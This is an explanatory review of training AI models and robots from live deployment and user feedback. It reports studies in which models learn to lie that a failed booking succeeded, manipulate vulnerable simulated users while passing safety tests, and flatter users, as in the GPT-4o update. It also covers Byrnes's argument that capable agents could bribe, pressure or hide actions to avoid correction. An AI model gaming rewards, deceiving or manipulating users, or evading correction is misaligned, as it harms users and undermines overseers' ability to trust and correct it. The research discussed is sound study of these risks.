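AgiBot's researchers have also had many robots learn together. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared model on 16 robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea, made juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. The robots sent each finished attempt to a central computer, which sent back a new version of the model every 50 training steps. After four hours, or about 60 hours across all the robots, the average score was 95 per cent.

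On the longer tasks, which take three to five minutes, the method scored 91 per cent, compared with 79 without the live stage and 68 for plain imitation. But these scores give credit for each part of a task, so a robot that fails completely at one of eight steps still gets 87.5 per cent, even if that failure means the customer gets no tea.

The largest experiment came in October 2026 from Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and AgiBot, as Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) reports. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the paper on it, describes up to 96 robots that learned from one another without new demonstrations or corrections, although experts had trained the starting model. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of the robot's observations from just before the attempt ended and searches the fleet's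 successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains more heavily on what the successful robots did in those moments.

In one of the five tasks, a robot takes two to three minutes to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Learning with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. Human operators using the same equipment succeeded 75 per cent of the time. With two failures in 120 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 94 per cent, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

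Smaller fleets did worse. With 16 robots the success rate was 86.7 per cent, and with eight the model ended up worse than it started. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more data.

Live training can make a robot worse even when the data consists entirely of successes. In a further test, the researchers turned off the search for relevant moments and let the 16-robot fleet train equally on all its successes. The success rate was then 64.2 per cent, about 15 points below the starting model. An intermediate interval between updates worked best. Sending out a new version every 500 training steps gave a success rate of 86.7 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for every 1,500 steps and 75 per cent for every 100.

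Both fleets worked on real objects, but it is debatable whether they were deployed. Operators set up the same few tasks again and again, marked the results and reset the tables. In one run, all 96 robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. The robots packed phones that people then unpacked, so they served no customers and their mistakes affected nobody outside the experiment. This was closer to practice than to deployment. These fleets learned quickly, whereas the robots that served customers in the laundromat and the warehouses learned only through the next model.

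Some researchers doubt that robots will need much live reinforcement learning. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulators built from real scenes. Physical Intelligence's Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg argue the opposite in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, because they think simulated data alone can't prepare a model for the complexity of the physical world. The fleet experiments don't settle this, because none compares live practice with an equally large effort in a good simulator.

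### Short tasks, quick verdicts

All these systems learn from tasks that are short, frequent and much alike, and they find out quickly whether an attempt worked.

| System | One attempt | Verdict | Interval between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | One choice of article | A click or none, at once | One visit |
| Cursor Tab | One code suggestion | Accepted or rejected, within seconds | 1.5 to 2 hours |
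| Composer | One response to a request | The user's reaction, usually within an hour | About 5 hours |
| π\*0.6 | A few minutes of work | A person's label at the end | Hundreds of attempts |
| 16-robot fleet | Up to about 5 minutes | A person's label at the end | 50 training steps |
| 96-robot fleet | Under a minute to about 3 minutes | A person's label at the end | 500 training steps |

These conditions make up for much of what live use lacks. The same suggestion can't be replayed to the same programmer, but thousands of similar suggestions on the same afternoon serve nearly the same purpose. The robots get even closer to replay, because a person puts the phone back on the table so they can try again.

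Nearly all the figures come from the organisations that built the systems, and several measure almost exactly what the training rewarded. Tab's acceptance rate, for example, is both its reward and its main result. A rise shows that the training worked as intended, but a programmer can accept a suggestion and find a bug in it a month later. The robot results are better because it is easy to check whether a phone is in its box.

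An A/B test also compares a new version only with the version before it. To show that training on live use works better than simulation, Cursor would have to put the same computing power and staff time into more simulated practice and compare the results. None of these companies has published such a comparison. They have also published little on whether practice at one task improves performance on another, such as whether a robot that practised packing phones gets better at packing shoes.

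Composer may soon become harder to train from live use. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours and hear from their users only occasionally. Users would then judge complete pieces of work, which should make each judgment more meaningful, but Cursor would get far fewer of them. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for single organisations, where feedback would be even scarcer.

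## Where the reward comes from, and how it misleads

Cursor wants Composer to help programmers, but it can train the model only on things it can record, such as whether an edit stays in the code. Any company that trains on live use has to pick such a proxy, and the training works only if improving the proxy usually helps the user. Live use offers five broad kinds of signal.

| Signal | Usual delay | Main source of noise | How a model could raise it without helping |
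|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up | Seconds | Few people rate, and many rate the tone | Flatter the user |
| Behaviour, such as keeping an edit or leaving | Seconds to days | People leave both when satisfied and when fed up | Attempt only safe edits |
| Written complaints and thanks | The next message | Politeness, and wishes that only one user has | Hide the mistake |
| Task outcomes, such as a passed test or a completed booking | Minutes to days | Checks that miss part of the task | Satisfy the check and skip the rest |
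| Distant outcomes, such as health or profit | Months to years | Everything else that happened in the meantime | Push the costs past the date of measurement |

The last two are the most grounded, in Silver and Sutton's sense, but also the slowest to collect. Most of the feedback companies can get quickly comes from users' reactions.

### What users' reactions reveal

Users rarely give explicit ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1 per cent of its messages. They react in writing far more often. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 everyday conversations from a public collection and found feedback in 85 of the 86 messages that users sent from the fifth turn on. Most of it was negative, and some of the rare praise was for complying with requests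 the model should have refused. When Liu and colleagues used the complaints to write better training answers, the trained model improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the complaints are more useful than such results suggest. They had two models revise faulty answers from real chats, with and without the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed it in 53 per cent with the complaint and 26 per cent without. For the cases where only the revision with the complaint had worked, they then asked a stronger model to pick the better revision. It picked the right one 34 per cent of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54 per cent for Qwen's.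 A developer who relied on such a judge could easily conclude that feedback was useless.

The figures for real chats are rough, because human annotators agreed only modestly with the automatic grader that decided what counted as fixed. The grader was much more reliable on errors that the researchers had planted themselves, and complaints helped there too. But revising an answer is easier than learning from it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also discarded about half of the complaints because they applied to one user only, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan. (Some methods train on the words of a complaint without turning them into a number, as *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes.)

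When a model is trained on users' reactions, thanks can do more damage than complaints. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a tiny language model shop in a simulated online store by day, and trained it each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. When Kongsilp chose the attempts by their true results, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Kongsilp then had a second model choose the attempts by reading only the simulated customer's reaction. One version of this second model counted polite farewells as approval, so when a customer who had got nothing warmly thanked the assistant for trying, it selected the failed attempt for training. In three of the five runs with this version, the score collapsed after the first night and never recovered.

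A stricter reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. With this check, four of five runs stayed between 53 and 60 for two weeks. But the reader accepted only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp couldn't establish why they fell.

Even a perfect reading of customers' reactions can't reveal what the customers don't know. Kongsilp also tried the stricter reader in a simulated customer-service job, where customers couldn't see the company's database. They sincerely thanked the agent for work it hadn't done, and 80 per cent of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. After training on the reader's verdicts, a model with 1.7 billion weights completed 4 per cent of its test tasks, down from 23 per cent. Training on the true results also lowered the figure, to 13 per cent, so misplaced thanks explain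 only part of the fall. These were very small models with simulated customers, and in the shop they mostly learned to finish a purchase. But a larger model would have the same problem, because its customers couldn't see the database either.

Kongsilp suggests watching what people do instead of relying on what they say, because someone may praise a purchase out of politeness and still return it. That would help, but behaviour can also mislead. Composer learned to avoid risky edits when its reward depended on users' behaviour.

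### Meta's hearts

Meta's experiment is a good early example of training directly on a rating. Han and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that predicts a reward, to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. If the share of hearts a user gave on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. The reward model predicted well across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in hearts from real users.

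Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In all three, the reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the second got 9.7 per cent more hearts than the first, and the third got 28 per cent more, or about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 per cent respectively.

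The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent in the first version to 2.8 per cent in the third. When a user typed gibberish, the third version sometimes said goodbye in every reply.

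The farewells can't explain much of the result. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, the extra farewells would raise the total by about 2 per cent, not the 28 per cent observed. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone, and it is less clear whether that was a cheat. The increase was largest in role play, relationship advice and companionship, where some users presumably want warmth. The effect on refusals was more clearly bad. Few people give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request, so the reward model gave justified refusals lower scores. Filtering the data barely helped, and Meta had to rely on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

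### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in public with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. An update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree) in check.

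A small change in how rewards are weighted can lead a model to favour flattery over honesty. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At 40 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. These numbers are invented, but they show how several modest adjustments can abruptly change a model's manner.

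OpenAI's automatic tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against a few testers' concerns. It released the update on the strength of the results, and later called this the wrong decision.

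The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

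The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. The testers were useful because they didn't base their judgement on those measures.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Both accounts appeared within days of the rollback, so they are evidence of what OpenAI intended, not of how well the changes worked.

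Ratings still have some value despite the episode. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong, and it can't say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

### When manipulation pays

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed, before the GPT-4o update, that a model could learn much worse ways to win approval than flattery. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

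In one scenario from Williams and colleagues, the model tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the assistant now talked people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

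In another scenario the model played a therapist, and only 2 per cent of its users rewarded it for encouraging habits such as drug abuse. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training mix, even as three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm but made the model look safer on the tests.

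Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward manipulation. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to find such users even if they are a small minority, but not how many real users would reward manipulation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some evidence from real users. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for such harm in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline.

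Some of these users had the model write every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and choose when to send it. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given that day, before any regret, would have rewarded the model for writing the messages. However, the study doesn't show that training on ratings caused any of these conversations, and some people may want to be told what to do.

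Replacing ratings with measured results doesn't remove the problem. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Sales are a grounded reward by Silver and Sutton's standard because they are a consequence in the world, but a false claim that sells a product raises them as much as a true one does.

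Newer models vary a lot in how much they manipulate. *CogManip* (2026) compares them in 1,000 scenarios and finds the strongest tendencies in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2. GPT-5.4 is about as capable but scored lower, so manipulation doesn't inevitably come with ability. Manipulation is also hard to measure with one test. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), the average correlation between model rankings on five different tasks was only 0.055, and the most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. A company that updates its model every few hours would need to check for manipulation in many settings after each update.

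### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton accept that a general assistant can't pursue one fixed number. They propose a reward with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network takes in measured signals and the user's goal, and combines them into a reward on which the agent trains. At the upper level, the user now and then reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network. Silver and Sutton give no formula, but one way to write the idea is

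$$\max_\phi\; U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \text{where} \quad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(g_t)\Big].$$

Here $g_t$ is the set of signals measured at time $t$, $r_\phi$ is the reward network with settings $\phi$, $\pi_\phi$ is the agent trained on that reward, and $U$ is the user's satisfaction with that agent. The agent gets a reward from every measurement, while the user only has to give feedback occasionally, so a little human data can guide a lot of training.

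One of their examples is an assistant that helps someone learn Spanish, with exam results as the reward. Suppose a week of drilling old exam papers adds 10 points to the learner's exam score and 1 point to a measure of how well they keep up a conversation, while a week of talking adds 4 points to the exam score and 8 to the conversation measure. An assistant trained only on exam scores will always choose the drills. After two months, the learner has excellent marks but can't order a meal in Spanish, and reports being unhappy with the lessons. In response, the reward network shifts half the weight to conversation. A week of drills is now worth 5.5 points and a week of talking 6, so the assistant switches to conversation without anyone rating the lessons one by one.

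This works because the learner found out in Madrid how useful the lessons had been. If the tutor asks for a rating at the end of each lesson, it may get the highest ratings by giving easy exercises and lots of praise, and the upper level will then favour whichever measurements go up with easy exercises. The proposal still depends on user satisfaction, the kind of signal that misled OpenAI, but it uses that signal less often and can wait until the user knows more.

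### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give advanced reinforcement learning agents goals that are safe for people, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are coming. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their proposal fails at a deeper level because a sufficiently capable agent could exploit any of the rewards they describe. A fitness assistant rewarded for steps could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. The Spanish tutor could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. If satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent could pressure the user into saying they are satisfied.

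Byrnes thinks the upper level doesn't help, because it only chooses among rewards of this kind, and all of them are bad. He imagines a hundred measured signals with an adjustable weight on each, and calls the result "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

Silver and Sutton had already argued in their essay that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent started to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward before it used up the planet's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes agrees that developers can fix today's agents this way. He expects this to keep working until an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and treats it as an obstacle to get around, for instance by hiding what it is doing.

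The disagreement is largely about how capable and independent the agent is. A tutor that can only send lessons and read the answers can't bribe an examiner. Byrnes replies that relying on such limits pits developers against increasingly capable opponents. That is a fair worry about agents with money and internet access, but a minor one about a tutor that has neither.

Byrnes is also writing about agents whose motives come almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are mostly safe from this problem because they pick up ordinary human behaviour from the text they imitate. A model that starts from human text and then learns from live use is in between, and his argument applies more strongly the more its behaviour comes from the reward.

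In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that reward gaming will return as a serious problem because developers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. That contrast is weaker for a learned reward network that understands language, which might be able to distinguish bribery from learning Spanish. But developers still have to train the network on something, and an agent can look for cases that the network scores wrongly. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did roughly this when a language model screened its training data.

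Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term results as a possible solution. An agent rewarded only for what happens in the next hour has little reason to seize control of an exam board, but also little reason to plan a five-year course. Long-term planning was a large part of what Silver and Sutton wanted.

### Results that arrive months later

Long-term rewards have a more ordinary difficulty, called credit assignment. When a result arrives, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused it.

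Suppose the tutor gives 180 daily lessons and the learner then takes one exam. As with the bicycle shop that closed after eight months, many decisions produce one result. If the learner does well, the plain policy gradient gives all 180 lessons equal credit, including the useless ones.

Adding more learners helps, but slowly. Suppose that on each of 180 days the tutor picks at random between a lesson that adds a point to the final score and one that takes a point away, and that nothing else affects the score. Each day's choice then has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{180}$, or about 0.07, with the final score. A standard test would need about 1,400 learners to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In reality the tutor would need more, because scores also vary for other reasons, such as illness on the day of the exam or Spanish practice with relatives.

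The usual remedy is a value function like the one Physical Intelligence used for its robots. For the tutor, it would forecast the exam score after every lesson. If a quiz after a lesson on verbs raises the forecast from 70 to 73, that lesson gets 3 points of credit months before the exam. The credits for the whole course add up to the actual score minus the first forecast. Silver and Sutton want to revive such methods for streams of experience that haven't ended.

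But a value function has to learn its forecasts from completed courses, and those forecasts can rise after actions that predict success without causing it. Keen learners book extra lessons and also pass more exams, so the forecast may rise whenever someone books a lesson, even if the lesson does nothing. The tutor could test whether extra lessons help by offering them to a random half of its learners and comparing pass rates with the other half. Someone who uses an agent to run a single company for five years can't run this kind of test, because they have no comparison group.

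Researchers have had trouble with delays much shorter than six months. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to predict than heart reactions. When Williams and colleagues tried to train over conversations of up to ten steps, training was so unstable that it produced no more manipulation than training over one or two steps. OpenAI faces the same difficulty in its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. By the time a user's satisfaction over six months is known, the user has had hundreds of conversations, probably with several versions of the model.

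## Turning written feedback and single attempts into weight updates

A user's next message often explains what went wrong, and it arrives long before anyone could measure the user's satisfaction over six months. But standard reinforcement learning needs a numerical score rather than written feedback. It also needs several attempts at the same task to compare, and a user normally gives a task only once.

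### Why one attempt is a noisy guide

In practice, developers estimate the policy gradient from a group of $G$ attempts at one task:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th attempt, $r_i$ is its reward, and $b$ is a baseline, the expected reward on this task. In GRPO, $b$ is the group's average reward. If there is only one attempt, that average is the attempt's own reward, so $r_i - b$ is zero and the model learns nothing.

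A developer can instead take the baseline from other tasks, but then the agent gets credit for being given an easy task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90 per cent success rate, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent success rate. With an overall baseline of 0.5, the agent earns +0.5 for succeeding at an easy task even if it worked clumsily, and −0.5 for failing at a hard one even if its attempt was clever. These errors cancel out over many tasks because the agent doesn't choose which kind it gets. But the average squared value of $r - b$ is 0.25, compared with 0.09 if the developer knew the success rate for each kind of task and used it as the baseline, so the agent needs roughly 2.8 times as many attempts to learn equally well.

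More data reduces this noise, but it doesn't solve the problem that *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the exploration bottleneck. If an agent's report scores 0.4 out of 1, the score may be accurate, but it doesn't provide an example of a better report. Making the bad report less probable shifts probability to countless other reports, most of them no better.

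### Self-distillation, step by step

Language models can already use written feedback while it is in their context. Self-distillation trains the model to behave without the feedback as it behaves with it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and a user or a program responds in words.
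2. Software adds that response to the context and runs the same model over the answer it has already written. The model writes nothing new. It only gives a fresh probability for every possible token at each position.
3. The software compares these probabilities with the ones the model gave before the feedback.
4. An update moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with it.

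Researchers call the model with feedback the teacher and the model without it the student, although both are the same network. The update reduces the total divergence between them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $f$ is the feedback, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The KL divergence is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The developer holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update because otherwise the model could also reduce the divergence by learning to ignore feedback.

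Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The decisive position comes just after `range(1, n`, where a plus sign leads to the original answer and a closing bracket ends the range one number earlier. Suppose the student gives the plus sign 90 per cent and the bracket 10 per cent, while the teacher gives them 20 and 80. (These percentages are invented.) The divergence at this position is

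$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15.$$

If an update moves the student's probabilities to 50 per cent each, the divergence falls to 0.22. At most other positions, such as the function's name, the feedback changes the predicted probabilities very little, so the update does too. A failing grade under GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the answer, including the correct ones.

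The method is still a policy gradient, but it replaces $r - b$ with a separate score for each possible token. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The plus sign scores $\ln(0.2/0.9) \approx -1.5$ and the bracket scores $\ln(0.8/0.1) \approx 2.1$. The method works without a reward, a second attempt or the right code.

This is why Patel favours self-distillation for updating the weights from a working session. But he notes in a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, so the teacher's feedback on those later tokens is of little use. He suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

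### Learning from error messages, examples and games

Hübotter and colleagues tested their method, self-distillation, on 131 competition programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as the feedback. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, solved 27.9 per cent of the problems before training, 41.2 per cent after an improved form of GRPO, and 48.8 per cent after self-distillation. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The final scores came from a larger set of tests on the same problems, so they don't show how well the model would do on new problems.

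The model also made several attempts at each problem, and if one succeeded, the teacher received that solution while assessing the failures. Live use wouldn't provide this advantage. Accuracy reached 48.3 per cent after 60 training steps with both the solution and the error messages, but 39.9 per cent with error messages alone, slightly below GRPO's final score.

Even so, feedback could help before the model had any success to copy, when plain reinforcement learning can't start. On nine very hard problems, repeated self-distillation found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for trying again and 35.6 per cent for keeping the feedback in the context. Customers wouldn't sit through that many attempts, though.

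The methods differ mainly in what information the teacher is given, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues give the teacher an expert's answer to each question. In one test, a model with 7 billion weights had to turn requests into the right software commands. It got 42 per cent right on its own and all of them right with the expert's answer in its context, so the model with the answer was a very good teacher for the model without it.

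Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. It then answered 89 per cent of questions entirely correctly, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary training on question-and-answer pairs. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98 per cent, compared with 80 per cent. This method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. But an expert's answer is much better training material than a user's passing remark, and they leave learning from user conversations to future work.

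Both groups found that self-distillation needs a capable model. In Shenfeld and colleagues' science test, self-distillation did worse than ordinary training for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. Today's leading models are much larger, so they should make better teachers if the trend continues.

A long record of work is harder to use than a single error message. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage in which the model writes down general lessons from its attempts. The teacher then gets these lessons, and the student learns to act as if it had them. The Microsoft researchers also avoid rerunning the user's task by starting training from saved points in the record. At each point, the model writes only its next reply, which the teacher assesses.

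They tested this on two small text games without telling the models the rules. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, a model with 4 billion weights won 7.5 per cent of games at first. Training on its lessons raised this to 21.4 per cent, while training on the raw records raised it only to 7.8. In Frozen Lake, where the player has to avoid holes in the ice, a model with 1.7 billion weights went from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent with its own lessons, but only to 22.7 with lessons from a larger model. The smaller model may not have been able to carry out the larger one's advice.

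This is a sensible design for live use because a company can train on its servers without access to a customer's computer. However, the experiment had no customers. It also used a three-by-three grid game in which players are told when they have fallen into a hole, so the lessons were much clearer than they would be in office work.

### Learning from people's messages and edits

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used real people's messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. When a user complained about an answer, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it to address the complaint, then learned through training to prefer the rewrite to the original. In a second method, Llama wrote 64 answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best and worst based on a summary of that user's preferences.

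To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the Meta team kept the users' messages but had Llama write new answers, so the users' real complaints didn't always match the answers. For example, a user who had complained about a vague reply from ChatGPT now appeared to be complaining about a Llama reply they had never seen.

OpenAI's o3 judged Llama's answers against ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5 per cent of comparisons before training and 52.0 per cent after training on the rewrites. When Jin and colleagues instead trained it on answers it had written from scratch, without seeing the complaints, it still won 46.3 per cent. The complaints account for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained. The method also depended on an existing reward model to filter out bad rewrites and poor data. In a separate comparison, removing the filters cut the gain from 23.4 points to 2.5.

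In a small study, ten people preferred the trained versions to the original Llama in 73 to 74 per cent of comparisons. Jin and colleagues had no real conversations about mathematics, so they simulated users who pointed to a faulty step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes self-distillation on WildChat, using the user's next message as feedback. The training improved scores on standard instruction-following tests without damaging other abilities. These users were also talking to ChatGPT rather than to the model being trained, so a company that trains a model on complaints about that model's own answers should have better data than either experiment had.

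*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains Tencent's code-completion model on the code its users end up with, rather than on what they say about its suggestions. When the model makes a suggestion, the system saves the text just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, the system takes the code now between those two passages, and another language model trims it to the length of a reasonable suggestion. The completion model then trains on the trimmed code as the right answer. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward and no comparison between attempts.

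The service had over 10,000 daily users, who each sent an average of 273 requests a day. The main training set held 50,000 examples, less than 2 per cent of one day's requests. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent, while the team kept improving how it extracted and filtered the data. Outside users accepted 37.55 per cent of suggestions from the model trained this way, compared with 25.01 per cent from the earlier version.

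Those are large gains for a model with 6.7 billion weights, but the acceptance rate overstates them. The training examples included cases where the right output was no suggestion, so the model may partly have learned when not to suggest anything, as Cursor Tab did. The share of code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent inside the company, but that rise means the model wasn't just making fewer suggestions.

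Echo works because programmers have to finish the code anyway. Someone who asks an agent for a market analysis may be dissatisfied with it but never correct it. Even finished work can be a poor training target. Dong and colleagues worry about quick hacks, and if a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion and leaves it in place, the fault becomes part of the target for the next round of training.

### One attempt and one response per task

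Two experiments came closer to an agent that does each job once, but both had to simulate the users. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a score with self-distillation. After each user reply, a judge model votes on whether the agent's last step was good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a real correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint for the teacher. For example, "Thanks, looks good" would produce only a score, but "you should have checked the file first" would also produce a hint.

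Qwen3-32B simulated three users working on school math problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The agent, a model with 4 billion weights, had to satisfy each user's preference in its first response, without a reminder, for three sessions in a row. When it learned from all three users together, it took an average of 10.3 sessions to reach that goal with both kinds of signal, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Hints carry more information than scores, but many messages don't contain one.

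When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, about the same as the 15.1 that two note-keeping systems needed. The preferences were also very simple. For example, the program that checked the grading only required it to be at least 100 tokens long. These results show that a model can pick up a habit from a handful of conversations, but they don't show that it can learn a job that way.

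Tan and colleagues created DEAL, a test with harder tasks, including 1,800 in AI research and 2,000 in office work, such as analysing a spreadsheet and producing a report. The agent gets one live attempt at each task. A simulated user with a hidden marking scheme then responds once, with a score and a written comment.

Their method gets around the exploration bottleneck by having the agent retry tasks. The system saves the agent's workspace before each task. Once the user has responded, it makes seven copies of that workspace, and the agent attempts the task again in each. The original, frozen version of the model writes a marking scheme based on the task, the live attempt and the user's response, and uses it to score the seven new attempts. The update then favours the higher-scoring attempts, as in GRPO.

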